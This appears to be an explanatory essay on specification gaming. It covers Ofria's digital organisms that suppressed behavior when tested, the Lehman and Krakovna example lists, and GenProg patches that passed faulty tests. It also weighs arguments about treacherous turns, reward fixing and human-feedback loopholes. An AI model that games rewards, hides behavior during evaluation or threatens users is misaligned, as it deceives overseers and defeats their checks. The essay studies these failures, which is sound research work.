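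The rate of copying should have stayed flat, but after a while it began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that he was feeding the organisms the same numbers in every test. Some mutants carried code that made them stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they survived the test and copied themselves faster than their parents everywhere else. Ofria's procedure deleted the mutants that copied quickly during the test and left the others to multiply, so this behavior could spread without any organism being aware of the test.

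He then gave the test environment the same random mix of numbers as the normal one, so that the organisms couldn't tell the two apart. The rise slowed but didn't stop. The organisms now performed the helpful tasks only some of the time, and those that happened not to perform them during the test got through.

A simple model shows why randomizing was not enough. Let a mutant do the task with probability $p$, and suppose the test catches it only if it does the task then. It survives with probability $1-p$ and afterwards enjoys the benefit a fraction $p$ of the time, so its expected advantage is proportional to:

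$$p(1-p)$$

A mutant that always does the task gains no advantage, because the test always catches it. The advantage is largest, at 0.25, for a mutant that does the task half the time. More tests would shrink the advantage but never remove it. If Ofria had tested each mutant nine times, a mutant that does the task with probability $p$ would have an advantage of $p(1-p)^9$, which peaks at about 0.04 when $p = 0.1$.

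Ofria finally succeeded when he gave up on the separate test. He tracked the rate of copying along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Discover magazine printed most of this story in 2005, thirteen years before the collection appeared, and quoted Ofria paraphrasing the organisms' strategy as "Let's play dead". The magazine left out the part about chance, so the problem looks easier to fix in its version than it was.

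### Which of the stories are specification gaming

Lehman and colleagues sort their 32 anecdotes into four categories, under 27 headings.

| Category | Headings | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | 5 | The measure rewards something the researcher didn't want | Sims's falling towers, Krcah's jumpers, GenProg, Ofria's organisms |
| Unintended debugging | 6 | The result depends on a bug or flaw in software or hardware | Soft robots, aircraft landing, Q\*bert |
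| Exceeded expectations | 8 | A legitimate solution is better or stranger than the researcher thought possible | A robot that walks on its elbows |
| Convergence with biology | 8 | The results resemble something in nature | Parasites among self-copying programs |

Only the 11 headings in the top two rows are candidates for specification gaming, and one of those, which covers two robot arms, is doubtful. Researchers had locked the first arm's gripper shut, and the algorithm found ways to hit a box so that the fingers sprang apart and grasped it. A bug had disabled the second arm's main motor, but the arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow around. The heading is doubtful because both arms did what the task called for, although the researchers who locked the gripper had wanted to see how an arm manages without grasping. That leaves about ten of the 27 headings as candidates.

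The elbow-walker shows why the third row doesn't belong. Antoine Cully, Clune and others wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touches the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which it flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. The researchers wanted many different gaits and this gave them another, so it resembles AlphaGo's Move 37 more than it resembles the boat.

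Most of the biological cases have no specification to game. In Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that Tom Ray built in 1990, some programs lost their own copying code and used their neighbors' instead. Ray had set them no task, so reproducing was the only way to succeed, and these programs did.

Some cases fit more than one category. When researchers let populations evolve their own mutation rate, the rate almost always fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so stopping them protects average performance in the short run but ends all improvement in the long run. Lehman and colleagues discuss this among the biological cases, but Clune told the podcast that it was another example of naively asking for something and getting it.

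### What the collectors wanted

The collection was mainly for biologists. Many of them dismissed digital evolution as "only a simulation", and researchers in the field would answer with stories like these, which were not very persuasive as hearsay. A simulation that only returned what its programmer had put in could teach people little about evolution, and results that astonish the programmer are evidence that simulations can do more than that. But a bug can astonish a programmer too, so these results are better evidence that simulations are unpredictable than that they resemble life. This may be why half of the collection consists of elegant solutions and parallels with nature instead of bugs.

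Lehman and colleagues also advised people who use evolutionary algorithms to doubt their ability to write a good fitness function, expect to rewrite it several times, and look for loopholes as an adversary would. They also recommended reading published papers with some suspicion, because journals expect authors to report the final, successful experiment as if it had been the only one. According to their paper, every experienced researcher in the field knows about these failures, but hardly anyone has written about them.

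AI safety comes up only in the discussion at the end. An early version called it a "nascent field" and gave it one paragraph. Lehman and colleagues expanded this somewhat for the version published in *Artificial Life* in 2020. There they connect the misspecified fitness functions to reward hacking and side effects, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and offer the anecdotes as further concrete examples of how hard it is to predict what an incentive will encourage. They are fairly hopeful, writing that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, though they still get comical results in new simulations, and that digital evolution might be a good place for designers of reward functions to practice.

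The podcast's host raised the subject of safety, having just released an interview with Dario Amodei about accidents. The reply, which Misevic credited to Clune, was that the lessons are significant and apply to any system of incentives. People find loopholes in tax law, and students who grade each other on a curve mark their classmates down. Researchers should therefore expect to fail the first few times and refine what they ask for, and "ultimately you will get there". But they shouldn't assume they have got it right when a mistake would be catastrophic. They should keep the system in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where its failures can't hurt anyone. Misevic added that biologists had learned similar lessons from introducing rabbits to places where the rabbits ate everything.

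Clune and Lehman worked on machine learning at a large company and had not collected the stories to win an argument about superintelligence, which makes their accounts useful evidence. A skeptic could suspect Amodei of choosing an example to fit his "explicit strategy", but would have less reason to suspect Sims or Feldt, who were trying to get their experiments to work. The same researchers, however, regarded these failures as a routine part of the job that they could usually overcome with patience.

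### How writers on AI risk used the stories

The collection soon reached journalists, the humorist Janelle Shane and AI risk forums. *The many ways AIs behave badly*, a forum post about the paper, presented the cases as the behavior of existing agents, not theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence. It listed six kinds of bad behavior, including cheating on tests and deliberately crashing other agents.

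Two of the six were the elbow-walking robot and the parasites in Tierra. Lehman and colleagues had presented the robot as a success and the parasites as a parallel with nature, and neither fits a list of AIs behaving badly. A third was a tic-tac-toe program, written by a student at the University of Texas, that evolved to place its pieces very far away. The opposing programs tried to store a board big enough to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited the game. The move spread because it won. Nothing in the program represented the opponents' memory, so it did not crash them deliberately. A machine learning researcher who followed the post back to the paper would notice these differences, and might trust the rest of the argument less.

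*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) uses Ofria's organisms to defend one of Bostrom's more disputed ideas, the *treacherous turn*. Bostrom had considered the plan of keeping a superintelligent AI in a sandbox and releasing it only if it behaves well. He objected that a hostile AI would also behave well there to get out, and would turn on people once they could no longer stop it. Some people had told Muehlhauser that this was unrealistic even for a machine far more capable than any that existed. He answered that it had already happened at least once, twenty years earlier, in Ofria's experiment.

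The organisms' behavior counts as a treacherous turn only under the narrower definition that Muehlhauser gives in a footnote, in which a system learns to detect when someone is testing it, hides its undesired properties during the test, and shows them afterwards. The organisms fit that definition reasonably well, at least until Ofria randomized the numbers. But Bostrom's AI understands its situation and waits because it expects to achieve more later, whereas the organisms had no expectations. The case is strong evidence that selecting on a test can produce things that pass the test and keep the property it was meant to catch, but very little evidence that an AI would plan to do this.

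An Alignment Forum post linking to the essay, also titled *Treacherous turns in the wild*, blurs this difference. It connects the case to *mesa-optimizers*, which are trained systems that pursue goals of their own, and suggests that they might escape safety training by "realizing they're being tested" and then defecting once deployed. Ofria's organisms did not realize they were being tested. A skeptic may say that the analogy therefore fails, while a worried reader may say that if mindless code can get past a test, a system that understands the test should find it easier.

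Some of Muehlhauser's readers were not surprised. One said that people, like dogs, follow rules more carefully when someone is watching. Another mentioned Volkswagen, whose engineers had deliberately built cars to detect emissions tests.

The case also complicates the advice from the podcast. A sandbox protects people from a system as long as the system stays inside. One of the lead authors told the host that researchers typically then check whether what came out of the sandbox is safe to use. Ofria's test environment was such a check, and his organisms got past it twice.

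## The lists, how they spread and what a list can prove

In April 2018, about a month after Lehman and colleagues released their anecdotes, Victoria Krakovna published a spreadsheet with 30 examples of specification gaming. In her post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she explained that the examples were scattered across several lists and that she wanted one up-to-date list for AI safety research and discussion. She drew on Lehman's paper and on examples gathered by the machine learning researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. Many other entries came from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had started out looking for the source of a story about tanks.

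### The tank story

In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly in the laboratory but no better than chance when the Army tried it. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the story in his writing on AI risk, though he warned that he had never found an original source.

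Branwen thought a documented version would be useful to people working on AI safety. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen and several others searched for more than five years without finding one. The versions they found went back to 1992 and contradicted each other. In one, the network told American tanks from Russian ones by the brightness of the picture. In the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's version, the difference lay in how someone had developed two rolls of film. In a 2012 textbook, the photographer took pictures of the tanks in the morning and of the empty range after lunch, and the network learned the angle of the shadows.

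Branwen concluded that the story is an urban legend. It probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a 1960s conference, speculating about what might have gone wrong in some early military research. But the researchers had chosen their photographs in a way that avoided the problem.

Branwen advised people to stop telling the story and use real examples instead, and listed some on the same page. Krakovna later said that many of her entries came from that list, so part of the best-known collection of AI failures exists because someone checked a popular story and found that it was false.

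### The spreadsheet

Each row of Krakovna's spreadsheet has a title, a one- or two-sentence description, the original source, and the name of whoever supplied the example. Some rows also link to a video. The cases and their sources are varied, and anyone can propose an example through an online form.

| Entry | What happened | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | An evolutionary algorithm had to build a circuit that oscillates. It built a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. | Research paper |
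| Block moving | A robot arm had to slide a block to a target position on a table. It moved the table. | Bug report on a code-sharing site |
| Pancake | A simulated robot had to keep a pancake off the ground. It threw the pancake as high as it could. | Post on a game developers' site |
| Timing attack | An evolved program had to classify images. It inferred the labels from where the files sat on the hard drive. | Reader's comment under an article about Microsoft |
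| Roomba | A robot vacuum cleaner had to drive fast without hitting its bumper sensors. It drove backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. | Tweet |

Krakovna wrote that the category is somewhat vague but she wanted behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". She checked each submission against this rule and left out behavior that was merely surprising. A forum post had presented the robot that walks on its elbows and the parasites in Tierra as AIs behaving badly, but neither is in her spreadsheet.

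Some of her entries are debatable. She included the robot arm that forced open its locked gripper, even though the arm did what the task called for. She also included computer-controlled ships in the commercial space game Elite Dangerous that began to use extremely powerful weapons, apparently because a networking fault merged the statistics of different weapons. It isn't clear what objective the ships were gaming.

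The list grew from 30 examples to 50 by the time Krakovna reviewed it in 2019, and she and her DeepMind colleagues counted around 60 in April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated copy of the spreadsheet saved by someone else, has 62, the newest from 2021. Of these, 14 come from Lehman's paper and 10 credit Branwen. Most involve simulations or games. Only one involves a language model, which learned to produce obscene text after a bug flipped the sign of the reward.

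Krakovna also appears to have removed examples. In November 2018 the list included a skin lesion classifier that had learned to treat a ruler in the photo as a sign of malignancy, and a self-driving car that was rewarded for speed and spun in circles. Neither is in the later copy. The classifier fits her rule poorly because, much like the network in the tank story, it picked up a misleading pattern in its data rather than exploiting a badly written objective.

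Later she added two entries about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In one, it insisted to a user that a date in December 2022 was still in the future, and in the other, it threatened a philosophy professor. Someone collecting real-world evidence about AI risk wrote that they did not understand how either entry related to specification gaming. The complaint seems fair, since nobody has identified an objective that the chatbot satisfied by making threats.

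The newest large collection is *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), which presents 26 anecdotes representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Krakovna, Lehman and Clune are among the authors, who describe the paper as a sequel to the 2018 collection. It covers more of machine learning, including several language models. In one case, a team at OpenAI trained a model to write text that a program would score as positive, and the model began to steer every story toward a wedding party. In another, researchers evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers. Many of the prompts caused the program that judged the answers to label safe ones as unsafe, so the archive of prompts filled up with useless ones.

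Like its predecessor, the paper mixes such failures with real discoveries, including AlphaGo's Move 37, so not all of its 26 anecdotes are cases of specification gaming.

### Who read the list

In her 2019 review, Krakovna said the list had caught on far more than she expected, although she had spent only about ten hours on it. She thought it spread because it was fun, standardized, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative. People enjoyed reading about AI systems that cheat and posted their favorites on Twitter, and those who had submitted an example felt the list was partly theirs. She concluded that tools for explaining AI safety are more likely to have an effect if they are fun and easy to use.

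Other users on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, described how useful they found the list. One had often needed an example in conversation and had to invent one on the spot. They were confident that such things happened but couldn't be sure that their particular example had, which weakened the point. With the list, they could cite a real case and its source. Another called the examples a "proof of concept" that saved time when explaining safety problems. A third enjoyed the examples but didn't think the list was important, because it all seemed obvious and they found it hard to see why anyone needed convincing.

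These people were already worried about AI, so their comments show that the list helped them argue, not that it changed anyone's mind. The credits in the spreadsheet are better evidence about technical readers, because several researchers are listed there beside failures from their own work. David Ha, for instance, trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of a video game, and the agent learned to move in ways that made the monsters' fireballs vanish. Some of the other contributors, such as Jan Leike and Rohin Shah, worked on AI safety. Supplying an example shows only that a researcher thinks the behavior is worth recording, not that they think AI might be catastrophic.

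The list reached the general public in two waves. Boing Boing's *There's something eerie about bots that teach themselves to cheat* (2018) introduced it to the popular blog's readers in August. In November, according to Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, it drew new attention after the game developer Jim Crawford and other developers and journalists shared it on Twitter. General-interest blogs covered it within days.

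Some of the credit and references got lost as the list spread. A Boing Boing writer loved the list but wished it had links to the studies, and a reader pointed out that the original spreadsheet did. The same reader was annoyed that the media had picked up "DeepMind's version" instead of Lehman's paper, which had taken far more work and was, the reader thought, the source of most of the examples. The last claim was an exaggeration, because even if all 14 entries from the paper were among Krakovna's first 30, they made up slightly less than half.

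Readers drew different conclusions from the same examples. Jason Kottke's blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* went straight from the list to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. Mind Matters' *AI, it turns out, can solve any problem* (2018) quoted an old programmers' rhyme about a machine that does only what its owner tells it to, and compared the examples to the behavior of unwieldy bureaucracies. One Kotaku Australia commenter was "kinda freaked out" and thought of stories in which computers save the world by destroying humanity. Another seemed unconcerned and said that glitches were good enough for speedrunners, who race to finish games as fast as possible. A Boing Boing reader suggested that corporations might already be gaming their objectives in ways that have nothing to do with human well-being.

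The public saw the list mostly as entertainment, and the lesson each reader took from it depended on what they already believed about machines.

The list is still in use. Forum posts were linking to it as late as July 2026, when a write-up of an obedience experiment on language models cited it.

### What the number of examples can show

One well-documented case proves that specification gaming happens. A long list also shows how many forms it takes. The 62 entries in the saved copy of the spreadsheet include evolved creatures, robot arms, programs that repair software, and systems that learned their reward from human judgments. This range shows that specification gaming is not a quirk of one method or the fault of one careless laboratory. The oldest cases involve Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat was using in the early 1980s. It won a war game tournament two years in a row with fleets that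 exploited the rules, for example by spending its whole budget on a huge number of stationary, defenseless ships.

Krakovna also found the length of the list useful against people who answered each example by explaining how to close the loophole.

But a list can't show how often specification gaming happens, because nobody records the experiments in which it doesn't. Suppose researchers run $N$ experiments, a fraction $g$ of them produce specification gaming, and a fraction $s$ of those cases end up on the list. Then the expected number of entries is:

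$$L = N \times g \times s$$

As an invented example, suppose there were 100,000 experiments ($N$) and the list has 60 entries ($L$). If the share of cases that reach the list ($s$) is 1 percent, there were 6,000 cases, and 6 percent of experiments went wrong in this way. If $s$ is 50 percent, there were only 120 cases, or about one in 800 experiments. The list is consistent with both rates because it gives no information about $N$ or $s$.

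The value of $s$ also differs from case to case. People submit examples that are surprising or funny, so a dull failure is less likely to appear than one that sends a pancake flying out of sight. Researchers also often fix a faulty reward without mentioning it, as Lehman and colleagues complained, so many cases are missing. The list might therefore make the problem seem either more or less common than it is.

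Publicity changes $s$ too. After the attention in November 2018, Krakovna reported that a number of new examples had come in. The growth from 30 to 50 therefore reflects how many people had heard of the form at least as much as how AI systems were behaving.

The total also depends on how Krakovna divided up the cases. Karl Sims's creatures have three entries, for falling over, twitching and clapping their body parts together. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment has only one, although its description covers four exploits, including agents that climbed onto a box and rode it across the playing area. Seven projects account for 17 of the 62 entries, so "about 60" is not a count of independent failures, though this makes no difference to someone who only wants to show variety.

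A contest gives a better idea of how often agents game a specification, because many teams work on the same task. Dharna and colleagues describe one from 2021 based on NetHack, a dungeon game that players win by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. Agents win so rarely that they learn almost nothing if only winning is rewarded, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. This still doesn't give a rate, which requires researchers to choose the tasks in advance and count every run, as some later did with language models.

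To address a different kind of selection, Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged demonstrations, such as scenarios built to see whether a model will blackmail someone. They preferred cases where researchers were working on something else and the behavior surprised them. This answers the suspicion that someone arranged the result, though Dharna and colleagues still chose which surprises to include.

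### Whether the stories are true

An example that turns out to be false does more damage than a weak argument, because the point of an example is that it really happened. Some of the best-known stories about AI failures have this problem.

Branwen found a second case that people had changed in the retelling. A 2017 article described a neural network that was supposed to tell dogs from wolves but had learned to look for snow. The example came from a paper whose authors had deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice the flaw. The network did look for snow, but the article presented a deliberate test as an accident.

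Debunked stories can also stay in circulation. The AI Incident Database lists the tank story as incident 29. The entry includes Branwen's investigation as a report, but anyone who only counts incidents will miss the correction and include the story in the total.

The backwards Roomba is harder to judge. The only source in the spreadsheet is a November 2018 tweet by someone who uses the name Custard Smingleigh, posted when the list was going around Twitter. It reached Krakovna through a Tumblr blog. The story is plausible, because a learning algorithm that loses reward only when the front bumper touches something can avoid the penalty by reversing. But the spreadsheet has no video, code or paper for it, so nobody can check whether it happened.

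It is also one of the few entries about an ordinary product used in someone's home. When the person collecting real-world evidence asked for examples, someone offered the Roomba and the two Bing entries from Krakovna's list. People who want an example from outside the laboratory are therefore likely to choose one of the worst-documented entries.

In 2023, news outlets reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation because the operator kept stopping it from destroying its targets. The officer who had told the story then described it as a thought experiment. The story had become news because people believed a real system had done this. After the correction, it was an abstract argument that made the same point as the paperclip maximizer, and skeptics had a new reason to distrust the next example.

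Shortening a true story can change its meaning. In Krakovna's spreadsheet, a program-repair algorithm "learns to delete" the files with the correct answers, but in Lehman's account the deletion came from a chance edit. In another row, a robot hand "pretends" to grasp an object. In that experiment, people compared short video clips and chose the one that looked more like grasping. They saw the scene from a single angle, so a hand between the camera and the object looked right and earned reward. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Nothing in their account suggests that the robot represented the people watching it, let alone meant to deceive them.

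Wide circulation sometimes improves the evidence. The researchers who evolved the Q\*bert agent couldn't explain the blinking platforms. Kotaku reported that players had since reproduced the glitch, which involves stepping on certain blocks before the level changes so that the ending repeats. Krakovna's entry for another Atari game, in which an agent made a key reappear, now links to a discussion of whether this is a bug or something the game's makers intended.

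As the lists circulate, readers also add new stories without sources. One Boing Boing reader, who could no longer find the reference, described digital organisms that left the memory set aside for their world, waited outside it while the program wiped everything else, and came back to feed when it restarted.

Dharna and colleagues set out to prevent this. In 16 of their 26 cases, the researchers involved gave new first-hand accounts. The rest come from interviews and publications, with a source listed for each. They also say they verified the anecdotes' historical accuracy. Yet they describe CoastRunners as an Atari game from a standard set used to test AI, when OpenAI had trained its agent on a browser game. The mistake doesn't affect what the boat did, but a careful team that included the keeper of the best-known list missed it.

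## The argument from game exploits to AI risk, and the reply that the reward can be fixed

A boat that circles a lagoon for points harms nobody. People worried about AI risk showed the clip, and the lists of similar cases, to support a longer argument with five premises:

1. Designers usually optimize a proxy, because they can't write down exactly what they want.
2. Strong optimizers tend to find the places where the proxy and the intention come apart.
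3. Closing these loopholes one at a time does not end the problem.
4. The problem persists or grows as systems become more capable.
5. In a powerful enough system, the result can be catastrophic.

Exploits in games and simulators bear most directly on the first three premises, which concern systems that researchers can already build and test. A skeptic could accept all three and still reject the last two, but many listeners objected to the third. They replied that somebody had made a mistake in the reward and should fix it.

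### Designers usually optimize a proxy

Few people dispute the first premise. Some tasks, such as winning at Go, come with an exact objective, but most don't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula based on the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear what that formula should be.

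Researchers mostly deal with this by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined work that trained self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. The authors of eight publications explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had followed roughly the same procedure. They wrote down a weighted sum of several quantities, trained the car, and adjusted the weights or the quantities until they were satisfied with how it drove. Such a sum might look like this:

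$$R = w_1 \times \text{progress} - w_2 \times \text{collisions} - w_3 \times \text{jerkiness}$$

The weights imply tradeoffs, such as how many meters of progress are worth one collision. Designers can accept the weights without believing these tradeoffs are right, as long as they like the resulting driving in the situations they look at. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the weakness of this approach, which is that designers check a reward in the scenarios they think of, and the agent later meets others.

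### How often optimizers find the gap

The second premise needs explaining, because it isn't obvious why a search would land on a loophole more often than on the behavior the designer wanted. One reason is that there may be far more loopholes.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*, checked this for two systems that, like GenProg, repair faulty programs by looking for changes that pass a set of tests. The tests are the proxy for a correct program. For each bug, the changes a system could try typically included at most one correct repair, and wrong repairs that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common. A system that uses only the tests will therefore usually pick a wrong repair.

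Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a more general pattern. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and drew two random reward functions for each. They treated one as the true reward and made proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. Then they had an algorithm optimize each proxy with increasing force. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

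This figure isn't an estimate of how often real projects go wrong, because the proxies were random blends that no designer had chosen and the count includes drops of any size. But about four fifths of the experiments had no such drop, so the second premise describes a common tendency rather than a law.

### The case for fixing the reward

Many exploits had simple fixes. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which neural networks had to learn to tell food from poison. The best networks ignored nearly everything they could sense, because the researchers had always alternated food and poison, and a network could succeed by eating every second object. Shuffling the order solved the problem. In the video game NERO, evolving robots that were supposed to walk around walls learned to wiggle up them instead. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots began to walk around the walls.

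According to the same collection, the researchers eventually patched all of GenProg's exploits, such as the empty list that passed as a sorted one, and got improved programs.

The strongest form of the reply is that designers don't have to get the reward right the first time. When a reward fails in a simulator, they lose an afternoon but learn exactly where it was wrong, so the next version is better. Engineers in other fields work the same way, and people don't conclude from a list of software bugs that software can't work.

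Some numbers show why this might succeed quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong solutions that pass the tests for every correct one, and that each new test eliminates 90 percent of the wrong ones that remain. After three new tests, the number left is:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.1^3 = 1$$

The wrong solutions no longer outnumber the right one, and two more tests would make them rare. This depends on each test catching a steady share of the wrong solutions that earlier tests missed, and on somebody noticing that a solution is wrong.

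### One loophole and fifty loopholes

Krakovna used the length of her list to answer this reply. Any one loophole can seem obvious in hindsight, but people who see a list of fifty find it harder to believe that they would have thought of everything.

Psychologists call the underlying error *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. Lehman and colleagues warned readers about it and asked them to make allowances for the original experimenters. Someone who has just watched a tall tower score well for speed by falling over can see at once that the score should have excluded falling, but Sims did not foresee this, even though he knew far more about the simulation.

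Krakovna's point is a good answer to anyone who thinks a careful person would have written the reward correctly, but a weaker one to someone who expects to fix mistakes as they appear. The fifty loopholes came from dozens of different projects, most of which had to deal with only one or a few. The list therefore shows that designers fail to foresee many loopholes, but not that a project that fixes one will keep finding more. Testing the third premise requires looking at what happened inside a project after the first fix.

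Fixing the reward has had mixed results. Some of the people who evolved digital creatures needed one patch, while others found a second exploit after patching the first. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by a model that the physicists had checked thoroughly. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the algorithm then found another arrangement that scored extremely well and broke a different physical law, and the collaboration ended.

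A published evaluation credited GenProg with fixing 55 of 105 bugs in real software, and other researchers repeated the figure. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 bugs GenProg was credited with fixing, none of the patches produced the right output even on the test inputs. They had passed because some of the tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. Of the 110 patches that produced the right outputs on the tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program.

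Qi and colleagues then tried fixing the reward. They corrected the tests, added new ones that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again, but it produced no patches. They suggested that the changes GenProg could make may not have included correct repairs for these bugs, or that its search was too inefficient to find them.

These were different bugs from the ones in the anecdotes, so the two accounts don't contradict each other. Better tests did stop the gaming here, but they also showed that the algorithm couldn't do the job, which the faulty tests had hidden. It is better to know that an algorithm fails than to believe wrongly that it works, and in that sense the fix worked. But it came only after other researchers had accepted the faulty result, and only because somebody went back and read the patches.

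### What the Lego reward left out

DeepMind's Lego-flipping arm is a useful test of the reply that the reward can be fixed, because the original paper describes both the mistakes and the eventual success. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) found that the agent learned nothing from a reward for finished stacks alone, because random movements almost never produce one. So they added shaping rewards for the earlier steps. In the published version, the agent gets 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it.

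The brick counted as grasped if it was at least 3 centimeters above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That may be true of the final version of the reward, but an earlier version measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. DeepMind's 2020 post simplifies this into a reward for height. The reward was a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, so the arm gained nothing by lifting the brick higher.

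Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a stacked block would also require its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top face of the other block. The table adds these two conditions to the original condition, then adds a fourth. Only the flip actually happened, and the other loopholes are invented.

| Condition added | What the arm could still do |
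|---|---|
| The bottom face of the red block is high enough | Flip the block over |
| Its top face is above its bottom face | Hold the block in the air |
| Its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block | Press the block into place and never let go |
| The arm has let go | Sweep everything else off the table on the way |

The first three loopholes concern the meaning of "stacked", and a designer might well run out of those. The last one concerns everything the designer cares about besides stacking, which is a much longer list. Suppose a designer remembers each necessary condition with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others. The chance of remembering all $n$ of them is:

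$$0.95^n$$

The chance is 86 percent with three conditions, 36 percent with 20, and 8 percent with 50. The reply is therefore more convincing for a narrow task in a closed simulator than for a robot working in somebody's house.

Popov and colleagues reported two failures besides the flip. In one, the agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick because letting go would have made it lose the grasping reward before it earned the stacking one. The fixes worked in this narrow task, and the final agent stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials. They also found a remedy that needed fewer conditions. When training attempts began partway through a successful attempt by an earlier agent, rewarding only the finished stack was enough. This is good evidence for the reply, although the method requires an agent or a person who can already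 do the task.

The flip also fits the second premise less well than it seems. The agent collects reward at each of an attempt's 150 steps. Suppose it flips the brick by step 20, or stacks it by step 50. With the published values, flipping earns $130 \times 0.25 = 32.5$ over the rest of the attempt, while stacking earns at least $100 \times 1 = 100$. If the values were similar when the flip occurred, the agent had learned an easier behavior that earned less, and a stronger optimizer would have stacked the bricks. In the boat race, by contrast, the loop earned more than finishing.

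A designer can change how the agent treats the reward instead of trying to complete the list of conditions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that an agent should regard the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer tested a delivery robot's reward only on grass and pavement. If the robot meets ice, the reward is weak evidence of what the designer would want there, so the robot should be cautious. In their experiments, this approach helped with side effects and reward hacking.

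### When people supply the reward

Designers can also avoid writing a formula by letting people judge the agent's behavior. In the method that Christiano and colleagues developed, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function that predicts these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. If $r(A)$ is the total learned reward for clip $A$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is:

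$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

A reward learned from human comparisons can work better than a handwritten one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick and got a less elegant backflip.

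The same post describes the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object, and the formula shows how this can happen. Suppose people prefer a clip of a grasp to a clip of an empty hand 95 percent of the time. Then the learned reward for the grasp must be higher by $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. If people can't tell a real grasp from a hand hovering in front of the object, they will choose each about equally often, and both will get a reward about 2.9 higher than the empty hand. Hovering is easier than grasping and earns about the same reward, so training gives the agent no incentive to learn to grasp.

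The depth cues that OpenAI added solved this problem, so the reply works here too, but the loophole was of a different kind. The evaluators knew what a grasp was and rewarded something else because they couldn't see the difference, not because someone had left a condition out of a formula.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, have proposed a more ambitious version of the reply. Users would report how satisfied they are while an agent learns, and the reward function would adapt "to identify and correct any misalignment". *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes and disputes this passage. Such a system could correct what bothers its users but not problems they don't notice, and like the hovering hand, it might learn to produce more of those problems.

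Recent work has automated the cycle of trying a reward and fixing it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot on it, and uses the results to write a better one. To check whether high scores meant good behavior, two of its authors watched videos of the robots and rated them. For a robot arm doing simple jobs like pressing a button, their ratings of whether it had completed the task agreed fairly well with the benchmark's scores (a correlation of 0.78), but for humanoid robots the correlation was only 0.26.

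One robot learned to scratch a patient's itchy arm and scored well on the standard reward for the task, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Force isn't visible in a video, so an evaluator watching one could easily approve of this.

The standard rewards for making a humanoid walk and crawl also had loopholes. Nine of the 67 trained robots earned more than 75 percent of the standard reward, and the raters considered all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs that earned about as much by hopping while facing backward or rocking in place. The study had only two raters, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens. An odd gait is also not always a failure, since a designer may only care that the robot gets somewhere, but rocking in place is neither walking nor crawling.

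### A theorem about proxies

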